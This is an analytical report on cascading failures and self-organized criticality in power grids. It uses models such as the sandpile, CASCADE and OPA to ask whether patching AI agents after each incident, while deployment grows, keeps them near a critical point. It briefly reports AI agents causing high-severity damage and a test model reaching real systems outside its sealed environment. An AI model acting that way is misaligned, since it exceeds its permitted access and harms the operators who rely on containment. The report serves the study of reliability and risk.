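# Whether Patching AI Systems After Each Incident Pushes Them Toward Criticality

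## The question and the background it needs

Large blackouts usually happen by cascading failure. A transmission line goes out of service and its power shifts at once onto other lines. If those lines have little spare capacity, protective equipment disconnects them too, which shifts still more power onto the remaining lines. In November 1965, a relay disconnected one of five lines carrying power from an Ontario generating plant toward Toronto. The other four tripped within 2.5 seconds, and the disturbance spread, cutting power to 30 million people in Ontario and the northeastern United States. The blackout led the power industry to found the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) in 1968 to prevent another.

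Engineers repair the grid after every large blackout, but large blackouts keep happening. Others hit New York City in 1977 and the West Coast in 1982 and twice in 1996, and one in August 2003 cut off power to 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, in *August 14th Blackout* (2004), compared the 2003 failure with seven earlier disturbances and found many of the same causes, along with pages of recommendations that earlier investigators had already made. It also noted that very wide outages, though rare, occur more often than a normal distribution would predict. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost all of their electrical load in a cascade that lasted about 90 seconds, according to the trade outlet Digital Substation. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published an expert panel's findings on the blackout, with a recommendation for each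 of the many factors that had combined to cause it.

Part of the answer is neglect. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) lists untrimmed trees, poor operator training and a lack of tools for seeing the state of the system among the problems that earlier investigators had identified and that recurred in 2003. NERC conceded that it had no systematic way of tracking whether anyone had carried out the earlier recommendations. But the Task Force also pointed to strain on the grid that better record-keeping would not relieve. Demand had kept growing while utilities had undertaken no major transmission projects for 10 to 15 years, so they were running the existing lines harder and with less in reserve.

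A group of engineers and physicists turned that second observation into a general explanation. According to Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, two slow forces act on a grid in opposite directions. Growing demand puts more load on the equipment and makes blackouts more likely. Blackouts prompt engineers to add capacity and tighten procedures, which makes a similar blackout less likely, "at least until load growth degrades the improvements made". A weak grid therefore gets many upgrades because it has many blackouts. Once it is strong, blackouts and upgrades become rare, and growing demand weakens it again. The group proposed that the two forces balance near the loading at which a small failure can spread to any size.

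In the grid models, repair strengthens the grid and growth in demand weakens it. If demand stopped rising and engineers kept upgrading lines after each blackout, the grid would move steadily away from the dangerous loading. There is evidence that grid repairs work. Howland (2026), in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*, reported that US regulators credited better preparation and power transfers between regions with avoiding planned blackouts in the bitter cold of early 2026. One good winter cannot show whether the improvement will last, and the two explanations make different predictions about that. If neglect fully explains the blackouts, diligent follow-up would end them, but if Dobson and colleagues are right, it would only delay them, and how long depends on how fast demand grows. Another weakness of repair in their account is that it mostly happens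 after failures, so a grid gets little of it during a quiet decade.

The same question arises for artificial intelligence. Companies are giving more work to AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. When an agent does damage, engineers fix whatever they think went wrong, and deployment keeps growing. The failures are hard to anticipate. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), a reliability specialist's commentary on security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, concludes from them that agents "can behave in ways that humans would have never expected". Many fixes will therefore have to come after an incident, as they do on a grid. Does growth in deployment then use up the safety that the fixes add?

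### The sandpile

The vocabulary for this question comes from a toy model. Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987), in *Self-Organized Criticality*, were physicists trying to explain why the flow of the Nile, the current through a resistor and the light of stars all fluctuate on every time scale at once. They imagined a pile of sand and reduced it to a square grid of whole numbers. The number $z(x,y)$ at each site stands for the local steepness of the pile. Whenever it exceeds a fixed threshold, the site topples, losing four units and passing one to each of its four neighbours:

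$$z(x,y) \to z(x,y)-4, \qquad z(x\pm 1,y) \to z(x\pm 1,y)+1, \qquad z(x,y\pm 1) \to z(x,y\pm 1)+1$$

Suppose the threshold is 3. A site that holds 3 grains and receives one more reaches 4, topples and drops to 0. If two of its neighbours already held 3, they now hold 4 and topple too. The toppling continues until every site holds 3 or fewer. Grains leave the pile only over the edge.

A run of topplings like this is a cascade, a chain of failures in which each failure makes further ones more likely. Margin is the spare capacity left before more stress or another fault causes a failure. A site holding 1 grain can safely take two more, so its margin is two. The propagation rate, λ, is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. Most neighbours on a nearly flat pile have margin to spare, so λ is well below 1 and cascades soon die out. On a very steep pile, most neighbours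 are close to toppling, so λ is above 1 and a single grain can bring down most of the pile. The critical point is the level of stress between these two cases at which λ reaches 1 and cascades of every size become possible.

To reach most critical points in physics, an experimenter has to set some quantity, such as temperature, to exactly the right value. A sandpile reaches its critical state without this tuning. *Self-organized criticality* (Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld, 1988) describes building a pile from nothing, one grain at a time. The avalanches are small at first, but the largest ones grow as the slope steepens, until avalanches occur in all sizes up to that of the whole pile. The pile then stays in that state. A pile that starts out too steep collapses to the same state.

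The pile settles when just enough sites are below their thresholds to stop a disturbance from spreading without limit. It could not stay with every site exactly at its threshold, because one push would topple the neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on across the whole grid. That collapse would leave scattered sites below their thresholds, and these would block later avalanches.

At this point the sizes of the cascades follow a power law, meaning that large events become rarer only in proportion to a fixed power of their size. If $D(s)$ is the frequency of cascades that involve $s$ sites, then

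$$D(s) \propto s^{-\tau}$$

Bak and colleagues measured this on a 50-by-50 grid, averaging over 200 samples, and found τ to be about 0.98. A cascade of 100 sites was thus roughly ten times rarer than a cascade of 10, and the rule held across about two powers of ten before the edges of the grid cut it off. If failures were independent of each other, one would expect an exponential distribution, which falls far more steeply. With a typical size of 10 sites, a cascade of 100 would be about 8,000 times rarer than a cascade of 10, and a cascade of 1,000 would in practice never happen.

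Self-organized criticality is the tendency of some slowly driven systems, such as the sandpile, to settle near a critical point without anyone tuning them to it. The driving has to be slow so that each avalanche finishes before much new sand arrives. A power grid fits that description fairly well, since demand grows over years and a blackout cascade is over within a day. The analogy is loose in one respect, because an avalanche flattens the sandpile by itself, whereas a blackout adds no capacity to a grid. People have to add it afterwards, and they may do it well or badly, or decide to do something else.

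The sandpile model also describes real sand poorly. *Emergence and complexity in theoretical models of self-organized criticality* (2017) cites experiments with real piles as a prime example of a system that settles into one particular state but does not show avalanches on all scales there. Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues defend the theory, but in *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* (2015) they granted that it still had no unambiguous, unquestioned evidence outside computer models, although they thought work on the core idea was getting close to finding some.

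### Frequent failures, heavy tails and criticality

Saying that AI systems are "going critical" can mean that they fail often, that a few failures are far larger than all the rest, or that λ is close to 1. Evidence for one of these claims gives little support to the others.

The frequency and severity of incidents are not enough to determine λ. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) analyzes 547 incidents involving AI coding agents, of which 326, nearly 60%, were of high or critical severity. Nearly all the severe incidents came from tasks in which the agent could change something, while tasks that only involved reading were comparatively safe. That is useful to anyone deciding what an agent should have permission to do. But a collection of incidents leaves out the tasks that went well, so the 60% is not a failure rate. Even a high failure rate would leave λ unknown. A thousand agents could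 each make an unrelated mistake every day with λ at zero, while a power grid close to its critical point might run for years without a large blackout.

A heavy-tailed distribution is one in which extremely large events are more likely than they would be under an exponential distribution. A power law is one example. In *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature*, Marković and Gros (2013) showed that a power law can be hard to distinguish from other heavy-tailed distributions. Over a limited range, a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, can look just like a power law. Separating them takes large data sets that span several powers of ten. Even a true power law may have nothing to do with a critical point. A rival mechanism, highly optimized tolerance, produces heavy tails without critical dynamics in systems whose designers have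 tuned them to perform well in uncertain conditions.

Very large failures can also occur with almost no cascade. In a common-cause failure, several components fail together because they share a flaw, without one bringing down the next. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a fleet of software agents that all run on one underlying model. A bad update to that model affects the whole fleet at once, so adding more agents doesn't spread the risk. The 2003 blackout involved both a common cause and a cascade. Three high-voltage lines in Ohio failed within about half an hour because the same utility had let trees grow too close to all of them, which NERC classed as a common-mode failure. The overloads that followed set off the cascade. Estimating λ only from the number of lines lost that afternoon would give too high a value, because it would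 count the common-cause failures as part of the cascade.

Showing that a system is near a critical point requires evidence about how failures propagate, such as records of which failure set off which, or a sharp rise in the average size of cascades as load increases. Showing that it is self-organized also requires evidence of a restoring mechanism. *Writing as a Self-Organized Critical Process* (2026) describes this as a mechanism through which "deviations from the critical state are compensated by the system's own ...". For AI, that would mean finding that margin shrinks during quiet periods and recovers after incidents. Watkins and colleagues traced much of the confusion in the field to people who skipped these steps and took every avalanche, or every power law, for self-organized criticality.

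*World Model Science* (2026) reports the only direct test on AI agents, a set of twenty-two experiments that put agents under increasing stress during long tasks. Errors that had stayed local began to persist and spread to later steps that depended on them, which is cascading in the sense used here. However, the experiments did not reveal a universal or sharply defined critical regime, and part of the pattern came from errors that stayed in place once made. The experiments covered errors within agents' own work and did not test the slower loop in which companies respond to incidents while deployment grows.

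### What patching an AI system covers

Repairing a power grid can mean installing a thicker line, changing a relay setting or cutting back trees. Fixes to AI systems are just as varied. An incident-driven fix is any change to a model, its safeguards or its surroundings that somebody makes because of a particular failure. A new model that a company had already planned to release does not count, even if it is safer.

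Retraining changes the numerical weights that determine a model's responses. It has the widest reach because every agent running the new version gets the change, but for the same reason a mistake in it can become a common-cause failure. Engineers can limit that danger by releasing an update to a few agents first. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* treats such staging as a way to reduce the share of the fleet that one bad update can affect.

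The other fixes don't change the model's weights. A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that screens the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks what looks dangerous. It helps to the extent that the next failure resembles the ones its builders anticipated. A prompt rule is a line added to the model's standing instructions, such as one telling it never to delete a customer's files without asking. It takes almost no effort to add, but it works only if the model follows it. Prompt rules are part of the harness, the set of prompts, rules and tools that engineers place around a fixed model to make it an agent.

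A permission change also works through the harness, but it does not depend on the model behaving well. An agent without access to the command that deletes a database cannot delete the database, whatever error reaches the agent from elsewhere. This is probably the closest thing in AI to a thicker power line. Growth can undo it in much the same way, if the company later restores the access so that the agent can take on more work.

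Finally, some incidents begin in testing, when a model meant to stay in a sealed-off environment reaches real systems outside it. Engineers then repair the test environment by closing the stray network connection or correcting the faulty setting. This adds margin to the next test but doesn't change the model.

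## How one failure spreads and where the critical point lies

Electricity divides among all the lines of a network according to the laws of circuits, rather than following a route an operator picks. When one line trips, the flow changes on lines throughout the network. Much of the lost line's power moves to parallel paths, which can be far away, so the next line to overload may not be near the first.

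Dobson and colleagues explained in their 2007 overview that heavy loading makes every step of a cascade worse. When a heavily loaded line fails, it shifts more power onto the other lines. The larger jolt to the system also makes nearby protective devices more likely to fail. The other lines have less room for the extra power, and operators have fewer ways to respond.

Grid engineers guard mainly against the first step of a cascade. Under the usual n−1 criterion, a grid must be able to lose any single component without overloading another. Hines, Dobson and Rezaei (2015), in *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph*, simulated the loss of two components at once on a model of the Polish grid that met this criterion. They tried all 4.2 million pairs of its 2,896 lines and transformers, and only 3,170 pairs caused any further outage. Once a cascade had begun, outages caused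 further outages at a much higher rate. Most components caused no further outages, but a few caused many. In the paper's six-node example, the loss of one line led to 3.8 further outages on average, and no other line averaged more than one.

Real cascades also jump to distant lines. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2015), in *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, sorted 14 years of automatic line outages at one North American utility into 6,687 cascades. Of these, 84% ended with the first group of outages. In the cascades that continued, 60% of the steps went to a line that was neither the one that had just failed nor one of its neighbours, and half of the steps covered more than 100 miles of network. In the August 1996 West Coast blackout, none of the first 18 outages was on a line next to the previous one. Outages were grouped by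 timing alone, with any outage within an hour of the last one counted in the same cascade. Some of the long jumps may therefore be common-cause failures, such as a storm bringing down two distant lines.

The sandpile is a poor model of how one failure spreads, because a toppling site passes grains only to its four neighbours. The simplest blackout model from Dobson and Carreras's group is at the opposite extreme, with every failure affecting every component equally.

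### The CASCADE model

Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2005), in *A Loading-Dependent Model of Probabilistic Cascading Failure*, called it CASCADE. It has $n$ identical components. Each starts with a random load, any value between $L_{min}$ and $L_{max}$ being equally likely, and fails if its load exceeds a threshold $L_{fail}$. A cascade runs as follows:

1. An initial disturbance adds a load $D$ to every component.
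2. Every component whose load is now above the threshold fails.
3. Each of those failures adds a load $P$ to every component.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until a round passes with no new failures.

Their worked example has 1,000 components, the threshold and the highest initial load are both 1, and $D$ and $P$ are both 0.0004. Only the lowest initial load varies. Raising it increases the average load and narrows the range of initial loads below the threshold.

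At an average load of 0.8, the initial loads lie between 0.6 and 1, a band 0.4 wide. A load of 0.0004 is one thousandth of that width, so it is enough to topple about one component in a thousand. There are a thousand components, so each failure causes about one more. In general, if $p$ is the transferred load as a fraction of the width of the band, the propagation rate is approximately

$$\lambda = np = \frac{nP}{L_{max}-L_{min}}$$

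At an average load of 0.6, the band is twice as wide and λ is 0.5, while at 0.9 it is half as wide and λ is 2. Raising the average load by one eighth, from 0.8 to 0.9, therefore doubles the propagation rate.

| Average load | Initial loads | λ | Chance that nothing fails | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.61 | practically 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 to 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.003 |
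| 0.9 | 0.8 to 1 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

A disturbance that usually does nothing at the lowest of these loads usually destroys the whole system at the highest. Even at the highest load, one disturbance in five does little or no damage, so a few in a row without serious damage would be weak evidence of safety.

At a load of 0.9 there are also no medium-sized cascades. Once 499 components have failed, every survivor has received the initial disturbance and 499 transfers, which add up to 0.2. This is the full width of the band, so even a component that started at the lowest load fails. At a load of 0.6, the chance of a cascade falls roughly exponentially with its size. Cascades come in a wide range of sizes only around 0.8, where they follow a power law with an exponent of about −1.4 and the average number of failures starts to climb steeply.

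The model is simple enough to have an exact solution. Let $d$ be the initial disturbance as a fraction of the width of the band. The chance that exactly $r$ components fail, for $r$ below $n$ and $d+rp$ below 1, is

$$P[S=r]=\binom{n}{r}\,d\,(d+rp)^{r-1}(1-d-rp)^{n-r}$$

The last factor is the chance that the other $n-r$ components all started with enough margin to survive the disturbance and the load from $r$ failures. The rest of the expression covers the ways $r$ components could have failed one after another. With $r=0$, the full expression reduces to $(1-d)^n$, which gives the table's chances of no failure.

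Dobson and colleagues intended "load" in this model to cover any way in which one failure makes others more likely, not just electric power, and suggested that the model could apply to other large interconnected infrastructures. Because the model is so general, anyone applying it to a new case has to work out what the load, the threshold and the transfer are.

### Cascades as a branching process

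In a companion paper, Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004), in *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure*, simplified the model further. They treated a cascade like a family tree, in which each failure has a random number of "children", λ on average, regardless of what the other failures do. One initial failure then leads on average to λ failures in the next stage, λ² in the stage after that, and so on. If λ is below 1, the average size of the whole cascade is

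$$1+\lambda+\lambda^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\lambda}$$

The average cascade is 2 failures when λ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. The same loss of margin therefore does much more harm close to the critical point. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a failure to the average cascade, whereas raising it from 0.89 to 0.99 adds about 91. When λ is above 1, a cascade can still die out early by chance, but one that survives its first few stages usually grows until no components are left to fail.

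The distribution of sizes changes along with the average. Near the critical point, the chance of a cascade of $r$ failures is roughly

$$P[S=r]\propto r^{-1.5}\,e^{-r/r_0},\qquad r_0=\frac{1}{\lambda-1-\ln\lambda}$$

The first factor is a power law, and the second cuts it off at sizes well beyond $r_0$. When λ is 0.5, $r_0$ is about 5, so the power law is barely visible. $r_0$ rises to about 190 when λ is 0.9 and about 20,000 when λ is 0.99. A system with 1,000 components and λ of 0.99 would therefore show the power law over its whole range of sizes, even though it is still below the critical point. An engineer could not tell from the size distribution alone which side of the critical point the system was on.

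Otter proved in 1949 that the exponent at the critical point is −1.5 for almost any rule about how many further failures one failure causes. That is why a model as crude as CASCADE can come close to it. For the same reason, we would learn very little about how the failures spread from finding this exponent in a set of records.

Since λ is the product of $n$ and $p$, many unlikely interactions can be as dangerous as a few likely ones. With 1,000 components, the system is critical once each failure has a one in a thousand chance of bringing down any particular other component. Someone testing components in pairs would probably not notice a chance that small. In the branching-process paper, Dobson and colleagues speculated that connecting infrastructures, for example by controlling a power grid over the internet, could raise the risk of cascades in this way even if each connection were very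 reliable. They pointed out that many traditional grid controls instead keep components from interacting by separating them in distance, frequency or time scale.

The family tree is only an approximation, because a component in CASCADE often fails from load built up over many earlier failures and so has no single parent. The branching model agrees closely with CASCADE on small and medium cascades, but at λ = 1 it gives a 0.025 chance of total failure, compared with 0.003 in CASCADE.

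A more serious problem is that λ changes during real cascades. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, reanalyzed the same 14 years of utility data and found that the chance of a further round of outages rises as a cascade proceeds. The fitted curve implies a chance of about 16% after the first round, 38% after the second and just over half after the third. This rise agrees with the simulations of the Polish grid, and it is what one would expect if engineers protect a grid well against single failures but less well against combinations. An average λ dominated by the many cascades that stop immediately would make a grid look safer than it is.

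The same data give some support to the idea that stress helps failures spread. According to the fitted curves, 3.7% of the cascades that began during storms would reach ten rounds or more, compared with 0.4% of the others. Storms also break lines directly, so comparing peak hours (1.0%) with the rest of the day (0.4%) is probably a better way to judge the effect of load.

### Critical loads in simulated grids

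CASCADE does not model wires or generators, so it cannot show that a grid behaves this way. The group therefore looked for a critical load in simulations of power flow, including the OPA model, named after Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the university research consortium PSERC and the University of Alaska. In *Critical points and transitions in an electric power transmission model*, Carreras, Lynch and colleagues (2002) used a version with a fixed grid, leaving out the slow growth and repair they modelled elsewhere. The program calculates the flows, disconnects overloaded lines with a set probability, and repeats both steps until no more lines go out.

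Carreras and colleagues raised demand step by step on an artificial tree-shaped network with 382 nodes and found two kinds of threshold. The first came when demand reached the generators' total capacity. Unmet demand then began to rise smoothly from zero, but with an abrupt change of slope. The second came at 1.45 times that capacity, when the lines reached their limits and unmet demand jumped. The jump was partly a result of the design, because the researchers had set the limits so that most lines would reach them together. On a standard 118-node test network, which is more like a real grid, lines reached their limits at many different levels of demand, and the one large jump broke up into many small ones. A real grid may therefore have a range of dangerous loads, rather than a single critical point as in the models.

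When Carreras and colleagues let demand vary at random, the sizes of blackouts near the critical load followed a power law with an exponent close to −1. Well below that load, the sizes also followed a power law, with an exponent of −2. The researchers traced this second power law to the shape of the network rather than to a critical point, since the loss of a single line is enough to produce it.

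Nedic, Dobson and colleagues ran a more realistic test in *Criticality in a Cascading Failure Blackout Model*. They used the University of Manchester's blackout model, which includes unstable generators, malfunctioning protective equipment and operators who cut off customers to stop the voltage from collapsing. They simulated a European grid with 1,000 nodes and 150 generating units, starting from a snapshot its control centre had recorded, and increased the load from 1.2 to 2 times the recorded level. The average blackout size rose sharply at 1.94 times that level, where the sizes approximately followed a power law across almost three powers of ten. Two ways of estimating the exponent from the same simulations gave −1.2 and −1.5, which suggests that it can only be measured roughly.

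A critical load appears in very different models, which is good evidence that it does not depend on the details of any one of them. But in the Manchester simulation, the critical load was nearly double the load the grid was carrying. The fixed-grid models show that a critical load exists, but not whether real grids operate near it. To address that question, Dobson and Carreras's group needed the further argument about growth and repair.

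All these models also leave out a good deal. OPA uses the same voltage everywhere and omits the timing of events. Even recent simulations concentrate on overloaded lines. *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems* (Titz, Kaiser and colleagues, 2026) simulated about 1.1 billion double line failures for each of several stages in Europe's move to renewable power. If Europe stopped emitting carbon dioxide from its power plants but built no new lines, the peak of the paper's measure of long-distance power flow would be 17% above today's, and blackouts that cut off more than 80% of demand would become about a hundred times as frequent. Besides the extra flow, another cause is that a grid with fewer heavy spinning generators has less time to react when it splits apart.

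Titz and colleagues noted that the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal began mainly with unstable voltage, and that overloaded lines did not start it. The expert panel whose findings ENTSO-E published listed oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected or rapidly cut their output. A model that tracks only the load on lines would not have predicted that blackout, even if it placed the critical load accurately. A grid can have ample margin of one kind and hardly any of another, and a single measure of stress will not show the difference.

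### Why the exponent matters for risk

The risk from blackouts of a given size is their probability multiplied by their cost. If cost is proportional to size and the exponent is −1, a blackout ten times as large is ten times rarer and ten times as costly, so large blackouts contribute as much risk as small ones. With the branching process's exponent of −1.5, risk is inversely proportional to the square root of size, so a blackout a hundred times as large still contributes a tenth as much.

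If cascade sizes instead followed an exponential distribution with a typical size of 10, as in the earlier example, a cascade of 100 would contribute only about one eight-hundredth as much risk as a cascade of 10, despite doing ten times the damage. A planner who wrongly assumed that failures were independent would get this kind of distribution and conclude that large blackouts were hardly worth worrying about.

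These comparisons understate the risk from large blackouts because they compare single sizes, and there are ten times as many possible sizes between 100 and 1,000 as between 10 and 100. With an exponent of −1.5, all the blackouts in the larger range together carry about three times the risk of those in the smaller range. With an exponent of −2, the two ranges carry equal risk. Records of real blackouts give exponents between about −1 and −2. The cost of a very large blackout may also rise faster than its size, which would further increase the share of risk that comes from large blackouts.

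In the branching-process paper, Dobson and colleagues proposed keeping λ below a ceiling safely under 1. This would limit how far a cascade spreads once it has started, complementing the usual effort to prevent the first few failures. On a given grid, though, it generally means carrying less power. In the 2007 overview, Dobson and colleagues thought it premature to assume that running near a critical point is a mistake, because the extra power the grid carries there is worth money. Utilities would bear a certain, continuing cost to prevent a blackout that might not have happened for decades.

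## How growth and repair hold a grid near the critical point

In the fixed-grid simulations, researchers raised demand until the grid reached a critical load. The loading of a real grid instead results from many separate decisions by customers, utilities and regulators, and there is no obvious reason why these should bring it close to a critical point. To test whether growth and repair could do so, Dobson and Carreras's group added both to the OPA model.

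### The OPA model's slow loop

Carreras, Lynch and colleagues (2004), in *Complex dynamics of blackouts in power transmission systems*, gave the full rules. Each pass through the loop stands for one day:

1. Average demand rises by 0.005%. This compounds to 1.8% a year, the average growth in US electricity use over the previous two decades. The program then varies the loads at random to imitate daily ups and downs.
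2. If the generators' spare capacity has fallen below a set margin, the program enlarges randomly chosen generators until the margin recovers. It skips any generator whose lines could not carry the extra power.
3. Each line has a small chance of failing at random. The program works out any cascade that follows, just as it does on a fixed grid.
4. If customers lose power, every line that overloaded gets a higher limit the next day. The increase is a fixed percentage, between 1% and 10% depending on the run.

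Raising the limits represents everything engineers do after a blackout, from replacing equipment to rewriting procedures. Real upgrades take much longer than the one night allowed in the model, but Carreras and colleagues thought this difference unimportant because growing demand takes so long to offset an upgrade.

*An initial model for complex dynamics in electric power system blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2001) solves the loop exactly for a grid with only one line. The load climbs until it passes the line's limit and causes a blackout. The limit is then raised by a fixed percentage, and the load starts climbing again. If demand grows by 0.005% a day, it takes about 976 days to use up a 5% upgrade and about 1,906 days to use up a 10% upgrade, so a larger upgrade delays the next blackout but does not prevent it.

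Upgrading the lines that failed leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so the next blackout can start somewhere else. Dobson and colleagues observed that engineers can fix individual causes, but "there will always be some system weakness or trigger" that starts another cascade. They ran the model for 50,000 days, about 137 years, on a standard 73-node test network. The average loading of the lines rose for roughly 55 years and then levelled off. When the researchers varied the size of the upgrades a hundredfold, each line's long-run average loading barely changed. In a later run, which Dobson and colleagues described in their 2007 overview, the average settled near 70% of the lines' limits.

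Carreras and colleagues expressed the balance between growth and repair as an equation, which in words is roughly

$$\text{growth in demand}=\text{size of each upgrade}\times\text{blackout frequency}\times\text{lines overloaded per blackout}$$

The modeller fixes the growth in demand and the size of each upgrade in advance, so only the blackouts can adjust. The simulated grid ends up with just enough blackouts to trigger the upgrades that growing demand requires. But when each upgrade was smaller than 1%, the upgrades could not keep up with demand and the grid collapsed into constant blackouts. Even at 1%, each line needs another upgrade about every 200 days.

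Although the average loading is steady, blackouts vary widely in size. Their sizes followed a power law on both the standard 118-node network and the artificial 382-node network, with an exponent of about −1.6 on the larger one. To test whether the grid was near its critical point, Carreras and colleagues switched off growth and repair on three tree-shaped networks and set the load to its critical value by hand. The resulting distributions were nearly the same as those produced with growth and repair. The power law also covered a wider range of sizes on larger networks, as expected if only the size of the grid limits that range.

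The simulated grid also shows the restoring mechanism that self-organized criticality requires. Over periods longer than about two years, stretches with many line outages tended to be followed by stretches with few, because a blackout that takes out many lines leads to upgrades on all of them. Carreras and colleagues could not check for the same pattern in the real North American grid because 15 years of records were too few.

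OPA organizes itself only in part, though. In the 2001 version, generating capacity grew in step with demand. *Dynamics, Criticality and Self-organization in a Model for Blackouts* (Carreras, Lynch and colleagues, 2002) reported that a clear power law appeared only when generator upgrades responded to shrinking reserves and line upgrades responded to blackouts. Spare generating capacity also had to be about as large as the biggest daily swing in demand. The researchers chose that reserve themselves, whereas a sandpile requires no comparable choice. They acknowledged in the 2004 paper that they had no economic model of how the reserve would change over time and could not prove that OPA was strictly a case of self-organized criticality.

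A real grid may also never reach the balance. Few of a grid's rules and technologies stay the same for 55 years, and Carreras and colleagues thought it debatable whether a real grid ever settles into a steady state. Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues later tested OPA, including the slow upgrades, on a much more detailed network, a model of the western North American grid (*Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network*). But according to *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024), there is still too little statistical evidence that real grids organize themselves, even though models of this kind produce the expected distributions.

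### A simpler grid with the same outcome

Po, Yeung and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality*, modeled a grid whose power stations can supply any amount of power. The modelers therefore don't have to choose a generating reserve, and only the links between nodes can fail. The main version is a square lattice of 900 nodes, of which 5% are power stations and the rest are consumers.

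At each step, the program picks one consumer at random and raises its demand by a set fraction of the average. Any link that now carries more than its capacity breaks. The power shifts to other routes, which may break more links, until the cascade stops. The program then repairs every broken link, giving it a capacity that exceeds the current that broke it by a set fraction, and leaves the capacity of unbroken links unchanged.

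Cascade sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about −1.54. Po and colleagues varied the step size from 1% to 320% and got the same exponent each time. They also got roughly the same exponent on the 118-node network, although large failures became more common when they placed its power stations at random. As in OPA, blackouts were less frequent after a large one because it had led to so many repairs. The average loading of the links then rose slowly until the next large blackout.

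This is better evidence than OPA that the critical state can arise without tuning. It does not show what happens when the fractions for demand growth and repair differ, because Po and colleagues set them equal.

### A toy model of the balance

A toy model makes it easier to see what happens when growth and repair are unevenly matched. The model is this report's own illustration, and its round numbers do not describe any particular grid.

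Suppose that growth raises the propagation rate λ by an amount $g$ each year. Each year also brings $r$ disturbances, and each disturbance starts a cascade that averages $1/(1-\lambda)$ failures, as in the branching process. Engineers repair every component that fails, and each repair lowers λ by a small amount $u$. The yearly change in λ is then

$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt}=g-\frac{ru}{1-\lambda}$$

The two terms cancel when

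$$\lambda=1-\frac{ru}{g}$$

provided that $ru$ is less than $g$. Take ten disturbances a year ($r=10$), repairs that each lower λ by 0.002 ($u=0.002$), and growth that raises it by 0.1 a year ($g=0.1$). λ then settles at 0.8, where the average cascade is 5 failures. Ten such cascades a year make 50 failures, and 50 repairs lower λ by 0.1, exactly as much as growth raises it.

| λ | Average cascade | Reduction in λ from repairs, per year | Net change per year, $g=0.1$ | Net change per year, $g=0.2$ |
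|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.04 | +0.06 | +0.16 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0 |

If λ is below 0.8, cascades are small and lead to few repairs, so growth raises λ. If λ is above 0.8, cascades are larger, and the extra repairs lower it again. Doubling the growth rate raises the balance point to 0.9 and doubles the average cascade to 10 failures. The engineers then make twice as many repairs a year, each as effective as before, but the grid is closer to its critical point.

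When $ru$ is greater than $g$, λ keeps falling instead of reaching a balance, and the system moves away from the critical point. Every disturbance causes at least one failure, so even if no failure spreads, repairs lower λ by at least $ru$ a year, which is more than growth adds. With the same disturbances and repairs as before, this happens when growth is below 0.02 a year.

The balance can lie at any λ between 0 and 1, depending on the ratio of $ru$ to $g$, so it need not be near the critical point. At λ = 0.8, the power law in cascade sizes fades beyond about 40 failures. For λ to settle at 0.99, $g$ would have to be a hundred times $ru$. A loop of growth and repair is enough to explain why a system returns to the same level of stress after each disaster, but whether that level is dangerous depends on how fast the system grows and how much each repair achieves.

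### What the balance depends on

Demand has to keep growing whatever happens to the grid, or repairs would steadily lower λ. In 2007, Dobson and colleagues considered whether drastic energy saving or widespread local generation could suspend the growth in demand on North American transmission lines, but they thought it safer to assume that demand would keep rising.

Repairs can also cause growth. Ren, Dobson and Carreras (2008), in *Long-Term Effect of the n-1 Criterion on Cascading Line Outages*, cited earlier work showing that grid users may soon use up an improvement made for reliability, because sending more power through the stronger line is profitable. They compared this to widening a road, which relieves congestion only until more drivers use it. In the toy model, if users use up half of the margin that each repair adds, λ settles at 0.9 rather than 0.8, just as it would if growth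 had doubled. If they use up all of it, repair achieves nothing in the long run.

Repairs must also increase with the size of the cascade. OPA upgrades every line that overloaded in a blackout, so a large blackout brings many upgrades. Engineers might instead make one fix after each incident, whatever its size. If each fix lowered λ by 0.008 and there were ten incidents a year, the fixes would lower λ by 0.08 a year while growth raised it by 0.1. λ would then rise by 0.02 a year and pass through the critical point. If each fix lowered λ by 0.011, λ would fall by 0.01 a year instead. In either case λ would have no level to return to, because larger cascades would not bring more repairs.

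Even that kind of response may not be enough on a real grid. In the toy model, the average cascade grows without limit as λ approaches 1, so repairs always catch up with growth eventually. A real cascade cannot be larger than the grid, which limits the repairs that follow. This is why OPA can collapse when its upgrades are too small.

Delays in repair also matter, and when growth is fast they matter more than the OPA group's argument about slow growth would suggest. If repairs take effect late, λ rises past the balance before they do, then falls too far as they all take effect. With the original numbers, these swings die away if the delay is shorter than about three years. With growth doubled, the delay has to be shorter than about nine months, because the balance is closer to the critical point, where cascade size is much more sensitive to λ.

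The most questionable assumption is that engineers wait for something to fail. Real engineers also plan upgrades, which cancel some of the growth before it can do harm. In the toy model, λ would fall from 0.8 to 0.6 if planned upgrades cancelled half of the original growth. If they cancelled more than four fifths, repair would outpace the remaining growth.

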